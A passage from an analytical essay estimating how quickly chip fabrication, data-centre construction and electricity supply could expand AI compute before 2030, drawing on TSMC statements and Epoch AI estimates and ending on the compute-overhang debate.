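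The 12 to 18 months may be too short for a company that joins the queue for chipmaking machines now. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance, but in October it described tool supply as tight. Both statements can be true if TSMC has already reserved the machines for its existing plans. To exceed those plans, it would need machines that other companies may have reserved. A chipmaker that can't get machines delivered until 2029 would wait much longer than two years for its first extra chips.

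Factories also need clean rooms, the filtered halls where chips are made, to house the tools. On TSMC's April call, an analyst described clean-room space as a constraint on quick expansion. TSMC is closing two older fabs and using the space to support its newest processes, which can avoid a construction project but won't free much room.

Packaging tools arrive sooner. Chen put their lead times at seven to nine months at least in July, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave eight months in October. Including installation, new packaging capacity takes about a year if the building is ready. Test equipment is also scarce. Wei said in July that some customers' products needed more testers than before, and that TSMC was moving money between tools as bottlenecks appeared.

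### Building a new factory

Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Building a chip factory in the US took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020, and TSMC's Arizona project was expected to take about three. Permits and other preparation take additional time. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects politicians to make them less of an obstacle now.

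Wei's figures are a little shorter. In April, Wei gave a total of three to five years, with two to three to build a fab and another one to two to ramp it up, which means increasing output and yield until it reaches its intended production. In July, Wei spoke of five to seven years for TSMC's next process, A14, but this included inventing the process. Building a second or third factory for a process that already works doesn't require that stage.

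In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production scheduled for the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later. TSMC already makes 3-nanometre chips in Tainan, so it has experienced staff and suppliers nearby. It may also have prepared the site before the announcement, and full output comes well after volume production starts. Even so, the project suggests that four to five years is too long an estimate for an extra factory at an established site.

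TSMC can add a lot of capacity before 2030 because it has already made many of the decisions to expand. Three more 3-nanometre factories are due, one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona a few months later and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC expects its annual 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, although phone chips will use part of it. It expects to begin volume production on its A14 process in 2028. In all, it has almost 20 factories under construction.

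### What a decision in December 2026 could change

Suppose a chipmaker decides in December 2026 to make more AI chips than it had planned, using a design that is ready for production. The table combines the lead times above and assumes that memory and the other steps can keep up.

| Route | Extra capacity starts work | First servers running | Use before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch existing lines | January 2027 | Summer or autumn 2027 | More than two years, but modest volume |
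| Add packaging tools | Around the end of 2027 | Early 2028 | Nearly two years, if spare wafers exist |
| Add lithography tools to an existing fab | Late 2028 | First half of 2029 | Six months to a year |
| Build at an established site, on the Tainan schedule | Spring or summer 2028 | Late 2028 to mid-2029 | Up to a year, below full output |
| Build an ordinary new factory | December 2028 to December 2029 | Mid-2029 to late 2030 | Little or none |

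The lithography row assumes that ASML delivers the machine between December 2027 and June 2028. If it arrives at the start of 2029 instead, installation and ramp-up will finish between mid-2029 and the start of 2030. Packaging and server assembly could then delay most of the benefit past the deadline.

Even on Wei's figures, an ordinary new factory would reach full output between December 2029 and December 2031. Its first chips might arrive in time for a few experiments, but they couldn't support a large research programme before 2030. So research following a sudden scientific breakthrough in 2027 would mostly have to run on chips from factories TSMC had already decided to build.

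Extra packaging is the most useful investment on this list if unpackaged wafers are piling up or if TSMC can switch lines to make more wafers. But if wafers become the tighter constraint in 2027, new packaging lines will be partly idle. A company trying to raise output quickly would need to expand packaging, wafers and memory together, and the slowest expansion would determine when output could rise.

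### What money or AI could speed up

Wafer processing is slow because each wafer must go through hundreds of steps in order, many of which need a fixed time for heating, deposition or etching. A customer can pay for priority so that its wafers wait less between machines, but other customers' wafers then wait longer. Chipmakers can buy more production lines, but spending more does little to make each wafer finish sooner.

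AI has helped chip production only slightly so far. Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's own fabs had improved productivity by 1% or 2%. That is valuable to a company with TSMC's revenue, but small compared with the increases in chip output that AI developers want.

AI may save more time during the ramp-up. Engineers spend a lot of that time searching measurement data for the causes of faulty chips, and AI systems could plausibly do much of that work. If they halved the ramp-up, which Wei estimates at one to two years, an ordinary factory approved in December 2026 would reach full output between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. Engineers would still need to run wafers for months to test each fix. AI could also design better chips, which would raise computing power without requiring more wafers.

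Construction is easier to speed up with money, and TSMC is already spending it. Crews work in shifts around the clock at almost all its new fab sites, according to the Taiwanese report *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Since those sites can't add more working hours, further time savings would have to come from faster permits, better planning or robots. Epoch AI considers AI-optimised designs and robotic construction possible but speculative.

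Extra spending doesn't always buy extra capacity either. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason and higher tool prices as the second. As long as ASML's output is fixed, a chipmaker that pays more for a lithography machine mainly takes it from another chipmaker.

Part of the delay comes from caution, because chipmakers pay for factories years before they know whether customers will want the chips, and an empty fab is a very expensive mistake. In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" about AI demand and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. In July, he said that every customer tells the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore discounts its customers' forecasts and checks whether they have data centres ready for the chips. It has sent staff to the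 United States to inspect construction and power supplies.

This caution has probably made the shortage worse. The analysts who question Wei have assumed that demand for TSMC's newest processes exceeds supply by 30% to 50%. When asked whether the gap was larger than that, Wei gave no number but called it "very big". Some of the factories that could have filled the gap in 2027 would have needed approval in 2023 or 2024, when demand was much harder to foresee.

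Money could remove this kind of delay more easily than the others. AI developers could pay for capacity in advance or promise to buy the output, so that they, rather than TSMC, carried the risk of an idle factory. TSMC is already becoming more willing to invest. Analysts on average expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027, and UBS, a bank, forecasts $90 billion. But a guarantee signed in December 2026 wouldn't recover the time lost while TSMC held off investing, and the new factory it paid for would still have to be built, equipped and ramped up before researchers could use its chips.

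## How long it takes to build and power data centres

Chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with enough electricity and cooling. The largest AI data centres now need about a gigawatt of power, roughly what the city of Seattle uses on average. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That figure is measured from when crews begin clearing the land, so it excludes any time the developer spent finding a site and arranging its power. A campus also opens one building at a time, and the last may start operating more than a year after the first.

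Published power figures for data centres refer either to IT power, the electricity available to chips and other computing equipment, or to total facility power, which also covers cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* calculates total power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

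### From empty land to first use

Developers choose a site mainly for access to power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that they favour places such as Texas, where natural gas is abundant and regulation is lighter. Distance from users hardly matters, because a signal takes about 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes seconds to write an answer.

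The developer then needs permits for the building and for anything on the site that burns fuel. Even a data centre that runs on grid power has backup generators, and the plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238, all diesel. US clean-air law imposes heavy requirements on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. A gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit within hours, so developers use diesel only for emergencies. A developer can apply for permits before raising the money, which saves some time.

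After that, several jobs can overlap. While one crew puts up the building, others can install the outdoor cooling equipment and build an on-site power plant and the substation that brings in grid power. The chips take six to nine months to arrive and can be on order during construction. They need liquid cooling because a rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. The liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat to large chillers outdoors.

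Chip installation can't overlap in the same way, because the racks need a roof, power and cooling. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, racks and networking. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, it assumes a later start. The timetable is therefore roughly:

time to first use = site and permits + the longest of (building, power, cooling, chip delivery) + fit-out

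Faster construction brings the opening forward only if the building would otherwise have been the last of the overlapping jobs to finish.

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is the best-documented example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each stage from satellite images, company statements and official filings. Crews began clearing land in May 2024. By June 2025, the first building had its chillers, and Oracle, which owns the chips, was delivering the first racks. The building was in full use by late September, 16 months after clearing began. It cost $3.9 billion and has 103 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 127,000 H100s.

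The campus has eight such buildings. The third and fourth looked complete in March 2026 but probably didn't start operating until late May. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around 1 November. The whole campus therefore took about 29 months. After the first building opened, another opened about every two months on average.

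The first two buildings were easy to power because the site had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022. A gas plant on the site looked finished by March 2026, and a second, one-gigawatt substation looked finished by July. At that point the last four buildings had roofs, but crews were still working inside, so fit-out probably delayed them.

### Planned and actual dates

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when several sites would reach a gigawatt of total power. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates, converted from IT power to total power where necessary. It also includes xAI's first Memphis site and Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana.

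| Site | Milestone | Earlier expectation | Actual date or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | First phase | About two years | 122 days |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1 GW | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1 GW | July 2026 | About November 2026 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | More than 1.5 GW | Late 2029 or 2030 | January 2028 |

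The three sites that have reached a gigawatt were two to four months late. This delay is small for projects of this size and within the margin of error, since Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its dates to be wrong by more than six months. The evidence for a delay is strongest at Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle in April 2026 implied that only two buildings were running, and Epoch AI then moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

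Hyperion's expected date is now earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI used the campus as an example of a four- to five-year project. The new date implies about three years from December 2024, when Epoch AI's data on the site begin. But Hyperion has no computing capacity running yet, and New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene all fell behind schedule in the year before they reached a gigawatt.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, opened in April 2026 with about 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as Abilene's first building. Epoch AI expects that number to double in February 2027 and the campus to reach its full 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, about two years after opening.

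OpenAI's newer sites are on a slower schedule than Abilene, the first campus in the $500 billion Stargate programme. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists six more campuses in the United States. Work on five of them began between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects all five to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, about three years after work began. The developer of the Shackelford County site in Texas has promised to deliver the first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that the site had no IT power running in July.

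Plans can also change after work starts. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene and moved the capacity to other sites. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project, so the change may have reduced the world's supply of compute only slightly.

### Why Colossus was quick

xAI shortened almost every stage at Colossus 1. It moved into a disused appliance factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. It brought in mobile gas turbines and rented cooling equipment while permanent supplies were on the way. It may also have started using turbines before it had permits for them. And the first phase was small by today's standards, with about 100,000 chips and 139 megawatts of IT power.

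Colossus 2, a few miles away, is a fair test of whether this works at ten times the size, because xAI again used an existing building and gas turbines. Epoch AI's data on the site begin at the end of February 2025, when nothing was running. By mid-October it had 239 megawatts of IT power. That was 1.7 times the power of Colossus 1's first phase, and it took xAI nearly twice as long to install. The site had 946 megawatts in June 2026 and should have 1,531 in February 2027. xAI would then have installed ten times the power of that first phase in about two years.

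xAI did better when measured by compute. Colossus 2 was due to pass a million H100-equivalents by July 2026, after about 16 months. That is ten times the compute of the first phase of Colossus 1, but it needed less than ten times the power because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2's timeline is shorter than the 29 months Abilene took to reach a similar size, but four times as long as the 122 days xAI took to build the first phase of Colossus 1.

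The shortcuts are probably harder to use at a larger scale. A company can find one empty factory and rent enough generators for 139 megawatts, but few places have enough vacant buildings, gas pipelines and spare turbines for a gigawatt. The shortcuts still work well for the first part of a large site, which can run experiments while the rest is built.

### The record for a single site

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at one site had grown 3.3 times a year since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The trend is based on about ten data points, each uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

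The record for IT power has grown more slowly than the record for compute, doubling every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. The rest of the growth in compute, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes mostly from more efficient chips. The site with the most power doesn't always have the most compute. In November 2026, New Carlisle had the most power, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 had the most compute.

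In June, Epoch AI thought no site was likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion should follow with 3.7 million in January 2028. By September, Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to expand in February 2027, which would raise its power by about 60% and shorten the wait for a larger site.

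Epoch AI described the sites due around the start of 2028 as a return to the trend. That is a little generous, because doubling every seven months would give a record of about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, well above Hyperion's 3.7 million. The gap widens by the last quarter of 2028, for which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million at that campus, while the trend would give about 14 million. A site of that size would take two or three years to build, so one due in 2028 would probably already be under construction and visible in satellite images.

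The power estimates also suggest a slowdown. The three record-setting sites due in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the planned sites, it found that power doubled only every 20 months. It treats this as weak evidence because there are only five planned sites and companies may yet expand them.

Much larger sites are planned, but without firm dates. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus, about eight times the size of Abilene, from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). With the usual allowance for cooling, it would have about seven gigawatts of IT power. If the power record keeps doubling every ten months, a site will reach that size in early 2029. At the slower rate, it will take until 2031.

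### Waiting for electricity

Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that supplies the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned that large new ones could wait up to seven years for a connection. That is consistent with the five or six years that cloud companies mentioned to TSMC's chief executive. The utility may have to build new lines and power plants before it can supply another gigawatt, and other customers are already in the queue.

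Equipment is also scarce. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years, and GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, was selling turbines for delivery in 2028 and later. Demand from data centres has grown since, so these waits are probably not much shorter now.

Suppliers of turbines, transformers and switchgear have been slow to expand for the same reason as chipmakers. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that their factories take decades to pay for themselves, so at normal profit margins a new one makes sense only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. AI developers could make expansion more attractive by paying more or signing very long contracts, but a new factory would still take years to build.

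Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites use on-site gas plants. The Abilene site started with on-site gas and planned to use more grid power later. Epoch AI thinks such choices will probably save time but raise costs. Some projects mix sources. In June 2026 Google and the energy company Intersect launched a Texas complex that pairs a data centre with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*).

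On-site generation doesn't avoid the shortage of turbines. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres, and another 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid. Epoch AI expected all US AI data centres to need only 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Many of the planned plants will presumably be built much later or never, but those that go ahead will compete for the same turbines. A developer that hasn't reserved any may have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection.

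US power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI estimates two to three years for one that serves an AI data centre. A plant made of many small turbines, such as the ten-turbine plant at Abilene, can start supplying power sooner because each turbine can run as soon as it is ready.

A developer can sometimes get grid power earlier by agreeing to cut the data centre's demand sharply when the grid is busy, for a total of 1% to 5% of the year. This disrupts research little, because researchers can pause most experiments for a few hours.

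Small sites are another way to get power quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were behind schedule. It would take 33 to 50 of these sites to make up one gigawatt. They are less suited to a giant training run than to inference and modest experiments, which AI researchers also need.

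### Local opposition

Public opinion in the US has turned against data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and nearly all went against the industry. The measures restrict construction, but each applies only to the community that voted on it. A developer can therefore move a project elsewhere, but would have to find another site, apply for new permits and perhaps join another queue for power. Restrictions may also spare projects already under way. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, yet Epoch AI still lists the Stargate site there as an active development.

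State governments can cause wider delays. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals until regulators had audited every data centre that wanted to join the state's grid, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). The order could have delayed about 300 large projects but left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the election. The extension mattered because developers that avoid the grid by burning gas on site need air permits.

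Abbott's pause had little effect in its first months. Two campaign groups found that Texas regulators took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). Nearly $90 billion of data centres were already under construction in the state, and Industrial Info Resources expected the pause to have little effect on them (*Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*).

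By 19 November the grid audit was complete and Texas was reviewing permits again, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). The pause had lasted three and a half months at most, but governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new one in January 2027. New York still hasn't decided whether its governor's July order on very large data centres covers a disputed 500-megawatt project, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. A developer choosing a site now can't be sure that either state will let it build on schedule.

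So far, opposition has delayed new projects more than those under construction. It would therefore reduce compute mainly from 2028 onwards, when projects that now lack permits would have opened.

### A project started in December 2026

The earliest date a data centre can open depends mostly on whether the developer already has power. In November 2026, Galaxy Digital registered a new $1.3 billion building on its existing Helios campus in Texas and expects to finish it in June 2028, 19 months later (Voltgrid News, *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas*, 2026). If June 2028 is only when the building work ends, the chips will start running later still.

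A new gigawatt campus that matched Abilene's speed would open its first building in April 2028 and its last in May 2029. Construction and fit-out would determine those dates, as they seem to have at Abilene. On the three-year schedule of the newer Stargate sites, the campus would not be finished until the end of 2029, though researchers could use the first buildings a year or more earlier.

Without a power source, the same campus would have to wait for electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a large power plant ordered now would be ready between December 2028 and December 2029, if the developer could get turbines. A five-year wait for a grid connection would last until the end of 2031. So power is the slowest stage for most developers starting from nothing. Those that want a gigawatt of new research compute before 2030 will mostly have to use sites where somebody arranged the power before 2027.

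## How fast total compute can grow before 2030

Most of the compute that comes into use before 2030 will depend on factories and data centres that companies have already planned or started building. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, doubling about every nine months. If that pace continues for another three years, the computing power sold per quarter at the end of 2029 will be about 16 times what it is now. Forecasts for 2027 are a little below that pace, and the world's compute looks more likely to grow roughly tenfold than 16-fold.

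### Sales, stock and one developer's compute

Chip designers' quarterly sales add to the stock of compute, which is everything they have sold so far. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates this stock by adding up past sales, without subtracting retired chips. Leaving retirements out makes little difference because recent sales are much larger than old ones. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the last two years make up 84% of the total.

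When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock of compute grows at the same rate. After a sudden change in sales growth, the stock's growth rate takes a few years to adjust. Epoch AI reports that sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for Nvidia's new H100. That surge helped the stock grow by an average of 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The latest year's growth of 2.6-fold is what one would expect as the surge fades, so it isn't evidence of a new shortage.

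Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Rubin has since generated $20 billion of sales in its first quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's results show no slowdown yet. The company reported in November that its data-centre revenue had risen 110% in a year. Computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, a gain of 32% a year, so that revenue represents about 2.8 times as much compute as a year earlier.

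A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's if the developer increases its share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. It is still growing roughly fourfold a year, while OpenAI's spending is growing threefold.

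OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep quadrupling their compute every year until 2030 unless growth in the world's total compute speeds up. In the illustration used earlier, the two companies hold 27% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. Three more years of fourfold growth would multiply their compute by 64. If the world's total grew 16-fold over the same period, they would need 107% of it. If they instead grew a third faster than the world each year, their compute would grow 38-fold and they would hold 63% of the total.

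Once the two companies can no longer gain share, their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry builds. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth would then require global investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

### The projection to the end of 2029

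The basic calculation is short. There are 36 months between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, enough for four nine-month doublings:

growth = 2^(36 ÷ 9) = 2⁴ = 16

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 52 million by the end of the year, and another 16-fold increase would bring it to about 830 million.

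The table shows how the result changes if sales grow more slowly. It assumes that the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of the stock, as they do when sales double every nine months. "Better chips" means that computing power per dollar keeps rising 32% a year.

| Chip sales from 2027 to 2029 | Growth in quarterly sales | Growth in stock | Stock at end of 2029 (million H100-equivalents) |
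|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling every nine months | 16-fold | 16-fold | 830 |
| Spending rises 60% a year, with better chips | 9-fold | 11-fold | 580 |
| Spending stays flat, with better chips | 2.3-fold | 5-fold | 260 |
| Stay at the late-2026 level | None | 3.5-fold | 180 |

Even if chip sales stop growing (last row), the world will have 3.5 times as much AI compute by the end of 2029, because current sales are so large compared with all previous sales.

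Growing total compute sixteenfold in three years would be very expensive. Better chips would provide a factor of 2.3, so spending would have to grow sevenfold. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and would have to reach about $7 trillion a year.

The companies that pay for most of this don't plan to expand that fast. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, another 60% increase, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Part of the increase will pay for more expensive equipment, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes. Nvidia expects faster growth, with its revenue rising about 75% in its next financial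 year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Allowing for improvements in chips, these forecasts imply that sales of computing power will grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold in 2027.

TSMC's guidance points to a similar rate. In January 2026, TSMC expected its revenue from AI processors to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Computing power would then grow about 2.1-fold a year, if chips improve as much per dollar of TSMC's revenue as per dollar paid by the final buyer. The guidance may now be too low, since by July TSMC had raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026 from over 30% to slightly above 40%, as S&P Global reported.

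Cloud companies will also find it harder to pay for growth out of their own income. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so growth would depend more on whether lenders and shareholders stay confident.

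Electricity is another limit. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI. Even so, 16-fold growth in compute would need almost six times as much power as at the end of 2026. In late 2025, AI data centres had about as much power capacity as the state of New York uses at its peak. The stock of 830 million H100-equivalents would need about 11 times that capacity.

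If power arrives late, designers may still sell their chips, but the chips will sit in storage. Each extra three months in storage cuts working compute by about a fifth. If the average delay grew from three months to nine, working compute would grow tenfold instead of 16-fold.

A war or blockade around Taiwan could do far more damage than any of these, because nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC's factories there. Compute could also grow faster if AI earned so much that companies invested trillions more, but new factories ordered with that money would add little compute before 2030.

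### The argument from lengthening lead times

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in compute was likely to slow soon. Their argument starts with investors, who prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before paying for the next step. Increasing a developer's compute a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

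The next premise is that investors can't judge the returns from new compute until somebody has built it, trained a model on it and sold the model. Each step up in investment therefore takes at least as long as the lead time. Lead times also grow with the size of the investment, from about half a year for up to $1 billion of chips to four or five years for a $300 billion expansion that needs new chip factories. Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time on average.

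They apply this to OpenAI, whose compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

Most of that five-year delay depends on investors waiting for each expansion to earn returns before they fund the next. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so lead times would rise by less than two years. A company that ordered each expansion before the last one had earned anything would reach $1 trillion about two years late.

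In 2026, developers and their lenders mostly didn't wait. Growth at OpenAI sped up from the 2.2-fold that Edelman and Ho assumed to about threefold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an even clearer case, Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure expansion. Outside lenders have since provided or promised nearly $50 billion for it, and they arranged much of this before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

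About $35 billion of the money pays for Google's AI chips. Lenders release it in roughly 16 stages. Each stage depends on the delivery of more chips, which the lenders can claim if Anthropic stops paying, and not on Anthropic's profits, so the stages differ from the cautious steps that Edelman and Ho described. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has also agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. So investors did worry about the returns, but they charged for the risk or passed it to a supplier, and construction didn't have to stop.

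Investors also got evidence of returns much sooner than the argument assumes. Developers can run new models on chips they already have, and customers start paying within weeks. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. If revenue had been flat, lenders might well have behaved as Edelman and Ho expected, so one very good year doesn't refute their argument.

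That description fits chipmakers better than lenders. TSMC has held back for fear of idle factories, and Nvidia takes on some of this risk by promising to buy in advance. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Lead times for lithography machines and grid connections are also long. They have had little effect on growth so far because developers could take a larger share of existing compute and TSMC could switch production lines to AI chips. There will be much less room to do either by 2028.

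Edelman and Ho had several reservations. Better benchmarks might let investors predict a model's earnings without waiting for customers. A government could shorten lead times with enormous upfront spending, as in an "AI Manhattan Project", and robots might eventually speed up construction. They also thought a tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although their main estimate elsewhere in the essay is about a year. Even at a year, the effect applies to a developer's total compute. Developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger fraction of their chips for training, but this would leave fewer for experiments.

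### Older projections and a slowdown after 2028

The best-known projections from before the debate about lead times extended past trends to 2030 and checked whether physical limits would stop them. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as large as Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. OpenAI's planned ten-gigawatt campus could hold such a machine, but the campus has no firm date. Both projections concern the largest single system or training run, which can keep growing for a while after growth in the world's total compute has slowed.

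*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, argues that money will run out first. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 chips, to the one planned at Abilene for 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. Computing power rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Chips that do more computation per dollar account for a factor of 1.4 a year, and the rest comes from bigger budgets.

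If budgets keep growing at the same rate, the leading training system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, the 2028 cost is barely plausible, and the 2030 cost is impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, training compute will grow only through better chips, at 1.4-fold a year. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

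A commenter on the essay reached a milder conclusion from the supply of chips, estimating that factories would still expand production by about 30% a year after the boom and that each chip would improve by about 20% a year, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. Another commenter pointed out that Nvidia might have to cut its profit margins, making data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. According to a reply in the same discussion, this one-time saving would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years.

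The essay's financial limit looks less strict now than it did in 2025. Cloud companies expect to invest over $1.5 trillion in 2027, and a $140 billion system in 2028 would cost less than a tenth of that. But the physical limits look tighter. The essay projected that the system would match about 15 million H100s, whereas the largest site with a firm date in 2028 should have 5.1 million. A developer could link several sites for one training run, but construction may still slow growth in the largest systems before money does.

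A slowdown in budgets would also affect the growth of the world's total compute gradually. The table's flat-spending row roughly describes the essay's slowdown if it began at the end of 2026, and in that row total compute still grows fivefold in three years. If the slowdown began in 2029, it would hardly affect how much compute researchers have before 2030.

### Whether a pause would enlarge the overhang

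Growth in compute also matters to an argument about AI policy. In February 2023, Altman argued that it would be safer to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) sooner rather than later, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. This is Sandberg's point that AI arrives more gradually while chips are scarce, which would give people time to adapt. Opponents of a pause in AI development similarly expect chips to pile up during the pause and capabilities to jump as soon as it ends.

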